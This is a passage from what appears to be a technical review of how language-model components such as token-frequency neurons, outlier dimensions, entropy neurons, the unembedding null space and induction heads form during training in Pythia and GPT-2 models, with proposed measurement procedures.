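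The matrix continues to change after that. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked the rows of Pythia's unembedding matrix across 32 checkpoints and found that they reorganise most between step 512 and about step 1,600. In Pythia 160M, they could decode all 35 word categories they tested, such as animal nouns, from the rows by step 1,000. This fits with Cho and colleagues' suggestion that the matrix learns a coarse pattern of output frequencies before finer distinctions of meaning.

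Some frequency structure takes much longer to form. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared the distances between word embeddings at 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B. Embeddings of frequent words settled early, while those of rare words kept traces of their random initial values. Words of similar frequency rank kept moving closer together throughout training. These results suggest that a model's representation of frequency keeps developing long after it first becomes readable. They don't contradict the early linear encoding that Cho and colleagues found, because the main results concern pairwise distances between input embeddings.

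### Outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B

The final residual stream must also contain something that uses the frequency encoding in the unembedding matrix. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied one such mechanism and tracked it through training.

They gave eight models 50,000 passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long, and recorded the last-layer activations from which the model predicts the next token. They called an activation extreme if its absolute value was among the top 1 percent across all dimensions and passages. An outlier dimension is one whose activation is extreme in at least half of the passages. The fully trained Pythia 12B has 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120.

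Setting these 36 dimensions to zero reduced the accuracy of Pythia 12B's top prediction from 43.0 to 34.3 percent and increased the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, and its top prediction was "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. It was right 4.7 percent of the time, because "the" and "a" alone make up 7.5 percent of the correct answers.

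The outlier dimensions act almost like a constant. Even when Pythia 12B correctly favours a token like "States", they still strongly promote "the", and the other dimensions must outweigh them. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Qwen 14B showed the same general pattern. OPT 13B, Gemma 9B and Stable LM 12B differed in various ways, so models evidently don't need this mechanism.

Macocco and colleagues repeated the analysis at 15 checkpoints of Pythia 12B. The table shows nine of them.

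| Step | Outlier dimensions | Also outliers at the end | Accuracy, full model (%) | Accuracy without outlier dimensions (%) | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens predicted without outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 667 | 671 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 2,774 | 2,790 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 5,168 | 5,322 |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 6,071 | 6,463 |
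| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 6,105 | 6,756 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 12 | 32.4 | 30.7 | 6,472 | 7,466 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6 | 34.3 | 6,965 | 8,878 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1 | 35.7 | 7,346 | 10,466 |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |

At about step 500, the model predicts very few different tokens and overuses words such as "the", "that" and "and". But it has only one outlier dimension at this point, and removing that dimension does not affect accuracy. This is direct evidence that a model can favour common tokens before it has a specialised mechanism for doing so.

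Many outlier dimensions have appeared by step 3,000, but their effect on predictions takes much longer to develop. Removing them lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points at step 3,000, 3.3 at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end of training. When the mechanism forms therefore depends on how we measure it. The number of outlier dimensions reaches half its final value between steps 2,000 and 3,000, but the loss of accuracy from removing them reaches half its final value between steps 16,000 and 64,000.

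Which dimensions are outliers also changes during training. Only 11 of the 38 outliers at step 4,000 are also outliers in the finished model, compared with 18 of the 21 at step 64,000. The early outliers may therefore have been a less settled version of the final mechanism, or partly a different phenomenon.

Macocco and colleagues leave open whether outlier dimensions and token-frequency neurons are parts of one mechanism. The two may be connected, because many outlier dimensions coincide with unusually large entries in the main output directions of the last MLP, where token-frequency neurons are. However, the two studies detect different things. Macocco and colleagues set dimensions to zero, which removes a steady push towards common tokens, whereas Stolfo and colleagues replace a neuron's activation with its average, which removes only the variation between contexts and leaves any steady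 push in place.

Outlier dimensions may provide a default bias towards common tokens, which token-frequency neurons then adjust to the context. Neuron 23.417 would fit this role, since it suppresses common tokens. But that neuron is in a 410M-parameter model, and the outlier measurements throughout training are from a 12B-parameter model, so the connection is untested.

### What this implies for the neurons

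The early encoding of token frequency makes token-frequency neurons possible, but it doesn't show when they form, because the unembedding matrix would learn token frequency for unigram predictions even without them. A token-frequency neuron must also learn when to be active, which requires contextual information that the model acquires more slowly. It is therefore reasonable to expect these neurons to develop after the unigram stage, but this is an inference.

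Research on rare tokens gives some indirect support for gradual development. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons at successive checkpoints and ranked them by how much each changed the loss on rare English words. At early checkpoints, the influence of the top neurons fell with rank roughly as a power law. As training continued, the highest-ranked neurons became more influential than the power law predicted, and the gap was largest late in training. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found that about 1 percent of last-layer neurons in fully trained Pythia and GPT-2 models form this highly influential group. They found no such group when they measured the loss on common tokens.

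A neuron that adds or subtracts v would have a large effect on rare tokens. A neuron that promotes a few particular rare words, or an entropy neuron, could also have a large effect on the loss. Because neither study held the logits fixed along the frequency direction, the gradual growth can't be attributed to token-frequency neurons specifically.

### Running the test at every checkpoint

For a direct measurement in Pythia 410M, the computation should be manageable. Last-layer neurons affect the logits only through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, so a researcher can run the text through each checkpoint once and calculate all the ablations from the stored activations. The procedure could be:

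1. Calculate v once from the full training text, leaving out tokens that never occur.
2. Run the same sample of text through every checkpoint, and record the final residual stream and the activation of each last-layer neuron.
3. Replace each neuron's activation with its average at that checkpoint, and calculate the total effect, the direct effect and the change in KL divergence, including whether the divergence rose or fell.
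4. Repeat the calculation with random output vectors of the same length in place of the neuron's own, to find out what fractions arise by chance.
5. Trace the neurons selected in the finished model back through training, and separately select the strongest neurons at each checkpoint.

The random vectors in step 4 are especially important early in training. If the unembedding matrix has mainly learned token frequency, almost any change to the residual stream might change the logits largely along v, and ordinary neurons would then look like token-frequency neurons. This is a realistic concern because Cho and colleagues found that, in finished models, the directions most related to output probability are among those along which the unembedding matrix's rows vary most.

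Changes in the model's own lean towards common tokens are harder to deal with. During the unigram stage, the lean is close to zero at every position, so a small push along v in either direction increases the prediction's divergence from the unigram distribution, but only in proportion to the square of the push. Once the lean varies between contexts, the same push can increase or decrease the divergence by much more. A neuron could therefore appear to grow stronger, or to switch from moving predictions away from the unigram distribution to moving them towards it, without any change in its output weights or activations.

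To separate these possibilities, a study should report the neuron's push on the logits along v as well as its effect on the divergence. It should also report the model's average lean at each checkpoint, both overall and at positions where the neuron is active. Adding the same small multiple of v to every checkpoint's logits would be a useful comparison, because any change in the effect of that fixed push must come from the rest of the model.

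Another complication is that the unembedding matrix is immature early in training. He and colleagues used the matrix from step 1,000 to decode final residual-stream states from earlier checkpoints of Pythia 1B. Compared with using each checkpoint's own matrix, this lowered the loss by 1.50 for states from step 256 and by 0.15 for states from step 512. So before about step 1,000, a neuron may have little effect because the matrix can't yet fully decode what the neuron writes.

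He and colleagues also found this kind of delay for frequency information in small models with 31M parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the final state which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to. Early in training, the classifier did better than the model's own predictions, and the gap was larger when the unembedding matrix learned more slowly. The gap closed by step 1,024 in most runs, and by step 2,048 in the slowest. Decoding each early state with both its own unembedding matrix and a later one would show how much this delay affects the date assigned to a neuron.

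Finally, the test can misclassify entropy neurons as token-frequency neurons. Ablating an entropy neuron changes the scale of the final normalisation, which multiplies all the logits by the same factor. If the logits have a component along v, that component changes too, so part of the neuron's effect appears to go through the frequency direction. Repeating the ablation with the normalisation scale held fixed would remove this rescaling and leave only the neuron's direct effect along v.

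## Entropy neurons and the parts they depend on

Entropy neurons change confidence by shrinking every logit by about the same factor, whereas token-frequency neurons move probability between common and rare tokens. Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, so a neuron's direct contribution to the logits is almost useless for predicting its effect. They also need other parts of the model to be in place first, and for now the training history of those parts is the best evidence of when entropy neurons could form.

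### How researchers found them

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) presented a tool that draws the flow of information through GPT-2 as a graph. While browsing these graphs, Katz and Belinkov noticed MLP neurons that seemed to be active whatever the prompt. Over a set of factual prompts, each of the last six layers of GPT-2 Medium had at least one neuron that was among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 more than 85 percent of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, but converting the vectors into token probabilities gave distributions unusually close to uniform. Katz and Belinkov suggested that the neurons might act as a kind of regularisation, or as a constant bias in the residual stream.

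Gurnee and colleagues came across such neurons in a different way. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so they expected neurons with long output vectors to be important. Most of the ones they examined were uninteresting, but neuron 945 in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model was an exception. Its output vector was the 15th longest in the model, yet its effect varied less across logits than any other neuron's.

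The researchers fixed this neuron's activation at various values and, for comparison, did the same with 20 random neurons. Higher activation greatly increased the number by which the final normalisation divides. Entropy rose, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. Neuron 2882 in the previous layer has an output vector pointing in almost the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886), and raising its activation lowered entropy.

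Gurnee and colleagues were cautious about these results. Setting a neuron's activation by hand doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text, and a higher activation of neuron 945 sometimes lowered entropy. Stolfo and colleagues then studied the neurons at their natural activations and worked out where their output goes.

### From a longer vector to smaller logits

Suppose the final residual stream is a vector of length 10 and produces logits of 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it, in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. The final normalisation therefore divides by twice as much, which halves the part of the vector that affects the logits, so they become 2, 1 and 0. The top probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67 and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83, but the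 order of the tokens stays the same.

In general, adding a length n at right angles to a residual stream of length r multiplies the logits by:

1 / √(1 + (n/r)²)

The effect therefore depends on how long the neuron's contribution is relative to the rest of the stream. Adding a contribution of length 17.3 to a stream of length 100 would shrink the logits by only 1.5 percent.

If the stream already has a component along the neuron's direction, however, the neuron can either add to that component, which lengthens the stream, or cancel part of it, which shortens the stream and raises confidence. This could explain why neurons 945 and 2882 have opposite effects. It might also explain why neuron 945 sometimes lowered entropy, though Gurnee and colleagues didn't test that.

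LayerNorm also adds a learned constant vector after dividing. This constant's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink as the norm of the residual stream grows, so a larger norm moves the prediction towards the distribution the constant alone would produce. That distribution need not be uniform, so the ranking of tokens can change slightly. RMSNorm, which LLaMA models use, has no such constant.

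Stolfo and colleagues tested how an entropy neuron affects the loss on ordinary text by capping the activation of neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest in GPT-2 Small, at its average value. With the neuron working normally, the loss was slightly higher where the model's prediction was correct, but much lower where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" with high confidence after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting spike in the loss.

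### Measuring the indirect route

Stolfo and colleagues used three measures to identify entropy neurons and test how they work. The first is logit variance, which they adapted from Gurnee and colleagues. If w is a neuron's output vector and uᵢ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token i, then:

logit variance = variance over all tokens i of (uᵢ · w) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖w‖)

A neuron with low logit variance shifts all logits by nearly the same amount, which has little direct effect on the probabilities. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons had both very low logit variance and long output vectors.

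Low variance could mean that the neuron pushes all logits equally or that it hardly pushes them at all. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits the unembedding matrix's effect into perpendicular directions. Each direction's singular value is the length of the logit vector that the matrix produces from a unit vector in that direction. GPT-2 Small has 768 directions, and the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. The directions after the drop form the effective null space.

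The null-space fraction ρ is the share of a neuron's output length that lies in the k weakest directions:

ρ = ‖projection of w onto the k weakest directions‖ / ‖w‖

Stolfo and colleagues set k to 12 for GPT-2 Small and 40 for LLaMA2 7B, which is about 1 percent of LLaMA2 7B's directions. A random vector would have a ρ of about √(k/d), where d is the dimension of the residual stream, or 0.125 for GPT-2 Small and 0.10 for LLaMA2 7B. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons' output lay almost entirely in the null space.

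The third measure tests how a neuron produces its effect. Stolfo and colleagues compared the total and direct effects of ablating the neuron, as they did for token-frequency neurons. Here the direct effect is what remains when the final normalisation divides by the same number as before the ablation, so a large gap between the two effects means that the neuron works mainly through the normalisation.

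They applied this to six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, using 25,600 tokens of web text. The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but for the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the total. Across the whole last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest share of their effect pass through the normalisation.

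LLaMA2 7B also had a distinct group of neurons with high ρ that acted mainly through the normalisation. Ablating them over 4,000 tokens changed the entropy of the predictions but rarely changed the top token. Stolfo and colleagues found broadly similar results in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, though the size of the effects varied between models.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

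If entropy neurons work through the final normalisation, they should stop working in a model that has none. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models of four sizes. They replaced the varying divisor in each normalisation with a fixed number, one normalisation at a time, and kept training the model so that it could adapt. For GPT-2 Medium this took 500 steps. As a control, they trained another copy for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place.

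The same three neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium met the criteria for entropy neurons in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Ablating any of the three raised the loss in the original model. The effect was weaker in the control, probably because of the settings used for the extra training, and zero in the model without LayerNorm, as expected from the mechanism.

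The model could still predict text well. Its loss on OpenWebText was only 0.03 higher than the control's. But it had become overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its calibration error had risen to 0.034 from about 0.019. (The paper prints the earlier figure as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.)

So GPT-2 can work without entropy neurons, but its calibration gets worse. We can't say how much of that change comes from losing them. Baroni and colleagues think the rise in overconfidence is too large for these neurons to be the only cause, since the attention heads and MLPs also receive input vectors whose lengths vary more. Their training method also penalised differences in residual-stream length between positions just before the unembedding matrix, and entropy neurons work by creating such differences. The experiment also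 doesn't show whether a model trained without LayerNorm from the start would develop another way to regulate its confidence.

The most useful result for determining when entropy neurons form is that three neurons kept the weights typical of entropy neurons after losing all their effect. A study based only on weights could therefore classify a neuron as an entropy neuron at a checkpoint where it has no effect.

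### When the null space could form

An entropy neuron needs an effective null space, a long output vector and an input that indicates when confidence should be lower. An untrained model has no such null space because its unembedding matrix is random. For a random matrix with 50,257 rows and 768 columns, the smallest singular value should be about 78 percent of the largest, so every direction affects the logits about equally. Training must therefore create the null space.

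*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) has the closest thing to a direct record, a plot of the unembedding matrix's singular values throughout training. Godey and colleagues wanted to explain why small Pythia models get worse late in training. For example, Pythia 160M's score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, falls from 40.3 percent at its best checkpoint to 38 percent at its last.

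In models with fewer than 410M parameters, the singular values converged until they were almost uniform. Then the largest one abruptly grew far beyond the others, at roughly the time performance dropped. In larger models, the singular values were more stable and showed no clear trend.

Singular values can look nearly equal overall even when there is a small null space. One as small as GPT-2 Small's would barely affect the measure Godey and colleagues used, the KL divergence between the singular values, scaled to add up to 1, and a uniform distribution. If 12 of 768 singular values were zero and the rest were equal, this divergence would be only 0.016. Their results are evidence against a large null space in small Pythia models before the late collapse, but a dozen very weak directions could have appeared at almost any time. The collapse is also easy to misread because they divided all singular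 values by the largest one. When that one grows, the others look smaller even if they haven't changed.

Another of their experiments relates to how much a model loses by having a null space. They froze several pretrained models and trained new output matrices that could use only a limited number of directions. Performance began to drop noticeably when that number fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. GPT-2 Small has only 768 directions, so it might be expected to need all of them, including the dozen in its null space. Either the null space helps the model enough to make up for losing those directions, or they would have added very little.

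He and colleagues found that the strongest directions in Pythia's unembedding matrix move most between steps 128 and 512, just before the broader reorganisation that ends at about step 1,600. This doesn't show when the null space forms, because the null space consists of the matrix's weakest directions. Their main method reconstructs the matrix's rows from shared features and leaves 8 to 19 percent of the variation unexplained. The null space accounts for almost none of the variation between rows, so it could form without noticeably changing the reconstruction.

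The training recipe may also affect when the null space forms. He and colleagues trained 31M-parameter models, varying only the learning rate of the unembedding matrix, and each fourfold increase halved the step at which the typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. If the null space behaves similarly, it could form at different times in models that end up with almost the same loss.

GPT-2 and Pythia may also differ because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to produce logits, while Pythia uses two separate matrices. In GPT-2, the input embeddings therefore have almost no component in any direction that hardly affects the logits. In Pythia, the unembedding matrix can develop a null space without any change to the input embeddings. The point in training when these components form in one family may therefore not hold for the other.

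### Another use for the null space

Entropy neurons may not be the reason the null space exists. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied what components write into the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix and called these contributions dark signals. To test whether dark signals were noise, Cancedda divided the directions into 20 equal bands, from strongest to weakest, removed the weak bands from the model's intermediate vectors, and measured the effect on the loss.

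Cancedda linked the weakest directions to attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to copy has to attend to something. Many such heads attend mostly to the first token, which makes that token an attention sink. Attending to it nearly switches the head off, because the first token contributes so little to the head's output. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head's output vector from this token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

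For this to work, heads need some way to recognise the first token. A marker in the null space would be convenient because it could pass through the whole network without directly affecting the logits. Training might therefore create or preserve weak directions for attention sinks, and entropy neurons might use them later. The opposite order is also possible. The two uses may also involve different directions, since the weakest of Cancedda's bands contains 5 percent of the directions, several times as many as Stolfo and colleagues counted as the null space.

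Results from models without LayerNorm suggest that the two uses of the null space are at least partly independent. In GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, entropy neurons had no effect, but attention sinks were only somewhat less common. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. A null space at an early checkpoint would therefore show that entropy neurons were possible, but attention sinks could explain it equally well.

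### A long output vector

An entropy neuron also needs an output vector long enough to change the length of the whole residual stream. The initial random weights give all neurons in a layer output vectors of about the same length, so any large difference in length must develop during training.

In *Basic facts about language models during training*, the AI safety company Conjecture measured the overall size of the MLP weights in five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters. The size grew rapidly from the start, peaked between about steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declined. The decline was smaller in larger models, and in the largest it was closer to a plateau. Conjecture attributes the decline to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights after the model's representations have settled.

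These totals show when the layers grew, but a handful of unusual neurons would barely affect them. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer. If six of them had output vectors three times as long as the rest, the overall size of the layer's output weights would be less than 1 percent higher. The total would therefore look much the same whether entropy neurons grew during the general rise or kept growing while the rest of the layer shrank.

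The length of the residual stream also matters, because an entropy neuron's effect depends on n/r in the formula above. Conjecture found that the largest values in the residual stream rise quickly early in training, peak and then slowly decline. In the final layer, they fall almost to the level of ordinary values by the end of training. An entropy neuron's effect could therefore grow late in training without any change in its own weights, if the residual stream became shorter.

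### An input that varies with context

An entropy neuron that was always equally active would shrink the logits by a similar factor everywhere, and training could achieve nearly the same result by making the unembedding matrix smaller. To regulate confidence, the neuron must be more active where the model is likely to be overconfident, which requires information from earlier layers. Induction heads supply some of this information when text repeats (see the next section).

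No one has measured when this kind of information first reaches the last layer. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, provide some context by measuring how many directions the final state of the model makes use of. For each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 text sequences through the model and calculated pᵢ, the share of the variance in the last token's final state that lies along the i-th principal direction. Their measure, the effective rank, is:

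effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If the variance were spread equally over 100 directions, the effective rank would be 100. In Pythia and OLMo 2 models, it changed in three phases:

- In the warm-up phase, it fell rapidly and the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
- In the "entropy-seeking" phase, it grew two- to threefold, and the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short token sequences in the training text.
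- In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance became concentrated in the strongest directions again, and the models got much better at answering factual questions.

The second phase's name refers to the entropy of the variance shares pᵢ, not the entropy of next-token predictions, which falls throughout pretraining.

The first phase coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, which in Pythia ends at step 1,430. During this phase, the final hidden state contains little information about context, so an entropy neuron would have little to respond to. Cues from the last few tokens should become available in the second phase, and cues that depend on longer passages mostly in the third. This suggests that entropy neurons gain their full range of inputs gradually, but this is an inference from the behaviour of whole models.

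The geometry can't identify entropy neurons. When an entropy neuron's activation varies, it adds variance along one or a few directions, which would contribute to the concentration in the third phase. But other parts of the model, such as the outlier dimensions that favour common tokens, do this too. An ablation by Li and colleagues fits either explanation. Removing the ten strongest directions from Pythia 1B's final state hardly changed its accuracy on science questions (0.849 instead of 0.838), while keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.225. The strongest directions evidently carry little of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

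Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a simple linear model. The third phase appeared only if some tokens were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens, both of which are true of language models. In this linear model, directions that are already strong take up most of the new information. This could help explain why some directions of the unembedding matrix remain weak, but not why their singular values would fall almost to zero. The linear model also lacks the final normalisation that would make a null space useful.

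### Universal neurons in five GPT-2 runs

Nandan and colleagues tracked individual neurons across checkpoints, although they were not looking for entropy neurons. In their five GPT-2 runs, the share of universal neurons, which respond to the same contexts in separate runs, rose only from 4.74 percent at step 100,000 to 5.71 percent at step 300,000. In the last two layers, more than 90 percent of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one.

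This might suggest, but doesn't establish, that entropy neurons, which are in the last layer, had formed by step 100,000. That step is already a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show when anything already present by then had formed. Nandan and colleagues also didn't separate universal neurons into families, and entropy neurons would be a tiny minority of them. At the average rate of 4.74 percent, the last layer would have about 146 universal neurons at step 100,000. If a tenth of these stopped being universal, that would be about 15 neurons, more than twice the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small.

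The persistence figure also leaves out neurons that became universal later. Universality depends on which contexts activate a neuron, while an entropy neuron is defined by what its output does, so a neuron could respond to the same contexts from step 100,000 onwards and only later start writing into the null space.

### A test at each checkpoint

A direct test in Pythia 410M or 1B should start with the unembedding matrix. LayerNorm multiplies each entry of the residual stream by a learned weight before the unembedding matrix is applied, so the test should compute singular values from the weights and matrix combined. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries before computing the vector's length, so a neuron that adds the same amount to every entry has no effect on that length. The analysis should exclude that direction.

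A study has to estimate the size of the null space again at every checkpoint. If it always took the 12 weakest directions, it would find a "null space" even at step 0, where those directions affect the logits about as much as any others. It would be better to count the singular values below some fraction of the median, such as a tenth, and to report results for several fractions. The median is safer than the maximum because the late spike that Godey and colleagues found would make every other direction look weak.

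Re-estimating k also changes what counts as a high null-space fraction. In a model with 768 directions, a random output vector has a ρ of about 0.125 when k is 12 and 0.23 when k is 40, so a neuron's ρ could rise just because the null space had grown. The study should compare each neuron with random vectors at the same checkpoint and call it an entropy neuron only if its ρ is far above theirs.

The selection of neurons needs a similar safeguard. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that earlier work selected the six GPT-2 neurons with the lowest logit variance. Applied to training checkpoints, this rule would select six neurons at every checkpoint, whether or not entropy neurons had formed.

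A neuron's weights can fit the expected pattern without having any effect, so the study should also ablate each candidate twice, once with the normalisation free to change and once with it held fixed. The share of the effect that goes through the normalisation is meaningful only if the total effect is large enough to measure. Recording the change in entropy, the change in the top token and the length of the neuron's output relative to the residual stream would show whether a growing effect comes from the neuron or from a shorter residual stream.

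Finally, the study could compare neurons from one checkpoint with the null space from another. If an early neuron already writes into directions that only later become the null space, the neuron's output came first and the unembedding matrix adapted to it. If the null space already exists while the neuron still writes elsewhere, the neuron's output must have shifted into it later. The Stanford GPT-2 runs would show whether the order is the same in models whose unembedding matrix also embeds the input tokens.

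## Induction heads: when they form and how they activate entropy neurons

Repeated text is the best-studied case in which entropy neurons become more active, and in GPT-2 Small this response depends on induction heads. Researchers have measured when induction heads form in many training runs, which helps estimate when entropy neurons could begin to respond to repetition.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

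Suppose a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. An induction head attends to the earlier "Dursley" because it follows "Mrs", and raises the logit of "Dursley". A head's attention score depends only on what is stored at the current position and at the position it might attend to, so an earlier layer must first store at the position of "Dursley" that the previous token was "Mrs".

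Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads that works as follows:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now has a record that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with these records and attends to the position where they match.
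3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

Unlike bigram knowledge, which the model stores in its weights, the circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. It needs two layers of attention, and induction heads never formed in the one-layer model that Olsson and colleagues examined.

To find induction heads, researchers give the model a sequence of n random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Random tokens prevent the model from using ordinary word pairs. The prefix-matching score of a head is:

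score = (1/n) Σᵢ α(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

Here α(i, j) is the share of the head's attention at position i that goes to position j. The token at position i first appeared at position i − n, so position i − n + 1 holds the token that followed it. A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80 percent of the head's attention goes to that position. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, which the score doesn't measure.

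### The abrupt rise in early training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To gauge how well each model used context, they measured how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump.

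"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether induction heads caused the improvement in using context by changing the attention mechanism. Normally, a head compares the current position's query vector with a key vector from each earlier position. In the modified models, each key was a learned mixture of that position's key and the previous one's, so a single head had the information that a previous-token head usually supplies. One-layer models then learned to use context much better, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than their unmodified versions. Removing induction heads from small trained models also greatly reduced the benefit of context.

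The evidence is weaker for large models because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints per model and did no ablations. They also point out that some broader change, such as learning to combine the outputs of different layers, could have produced both induction heads and other ways of using context.

Induction heads improve predictions overall but introduce a new kind of overconfident mistake. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The loss on "Potter" rose while induction heads were forming, because the model now predicted "Dursley". A component that lowers confidence could reduce the loss from such mistakes.

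### Predicting the date from batch size and context length

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens doesn't apply to every training run. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with 50M, 125M and 350M parameters on a billion tokens of web text each. They varied the batch size B from 4 to 512 sequences and the context length C from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also analysed six Pythia models with 70M to 6.9B parameters.

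At each checkpoint they recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head. They then fitted three straight segments to the resulting curve and took the first bend, where the score starts to rise steeply, as the point at which induction heads emerged. A regression on 35 models gave the number of training steps U at that point:

U = e^13.26 · B^−0.37 · C^−0.62

Multiplying by the B · C tokens in each step gives the number of tokens:

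N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Doubling the batch size reduces steps by about 23 percent but increases tokens by about 55 percent. Doubling the context length reduces steps by about 35 percent and increases tokens by about 31 percent. So step and token counts from one run don't carry over directly to a run with different settings.

Model size had no detectable effect when Aoyama and colleagues included it in the regression (coefficient −0.003, p = 0.97). The predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. When they fitted the equation to four-fifths of the models, its predictions for the rest explained 77 to 93 percent of the variance.

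The equation's individual predictions are less accurate than the correlation might suggest. Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three random seeds each, and each configuration's average onset was within a factor of about 1.5 of the predicted value. The equation may also overstate how much earlier the onset comes with very large batches. With a context length of 1,024, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 moved the onset from about step 970 to step 810, while the equation predicts a move from about step 1,350 to step 810.

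### Applying the equation to Pythia

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the equation predicts that the rise starts at about step 410, or 0.86 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues fitted similar equations to three other measures: the head's contribution to the correct logit, the model's accuracy at continuing the repeat, and the average rank of the correct token. These equations give estimates between about steps 320 and 450. All four estimates fall between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 256 and 512.

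This isn't an independent test, because the regression included Pythia models. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the equation to only the six GPT-2 configurations with repeated seeds, and the average of those fits gives about step 330 for Pythia. But if larger batches speed up formation less than the equation assumes, the true onset could be later than step 512.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) directly measures the formation of induction heads in Pythia 1B. Xu defines a head's selectivity as its attention to the correct token divided by the attention that token would receive if attention were uniform. The strongest induction head in the finished model had a selectivity of 0.2 at step 256 and 3.9 at step 512. By step 1,000, at least one head had reached 125. The rise therefore probably started after step 256 and was well advanced by step 1,000.

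The window that Olsson and colleagues found would correspond to steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. It differs from the equation's result partly because it covers most of the improvement in using context, while the equation gives only the start of the rise in the best head. The training settings may also have differed.

Induction heads began forming between steps 256 and 1,000, after Pythia's loss on artificial unigram and bigram text reached its early low point at steps 64 to 256. This timing fits Belrose and colleagues' finding that Pythia 12B had begun to learn token frequencies from context by step 1,000. But models were still getting better at bigrams at that point, so induction heads began forming before bigram learning was complete.

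### How often and how reliably word pairs repeat

Batch size and context length predict when the prefix-matching score begins to rise, but the training text affects how fast it rises and whether it rises at all. Aoyama and colleagues selected 64-token passages so that the share containing a repeated token pair ranged from 30 to 100 percent. More repetition made the score rise faster but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. No induction heads formed when only 30 percent of passages contained a repeated pair.

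They then separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens in a passage that have already appeared in it. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the cat run", two of the six words are repeats, so the frequency is 0.33. The second "the" is again followed by "cat", but the second "cat" is followed by "run" instead of "saw", so the reliability is 0.5.

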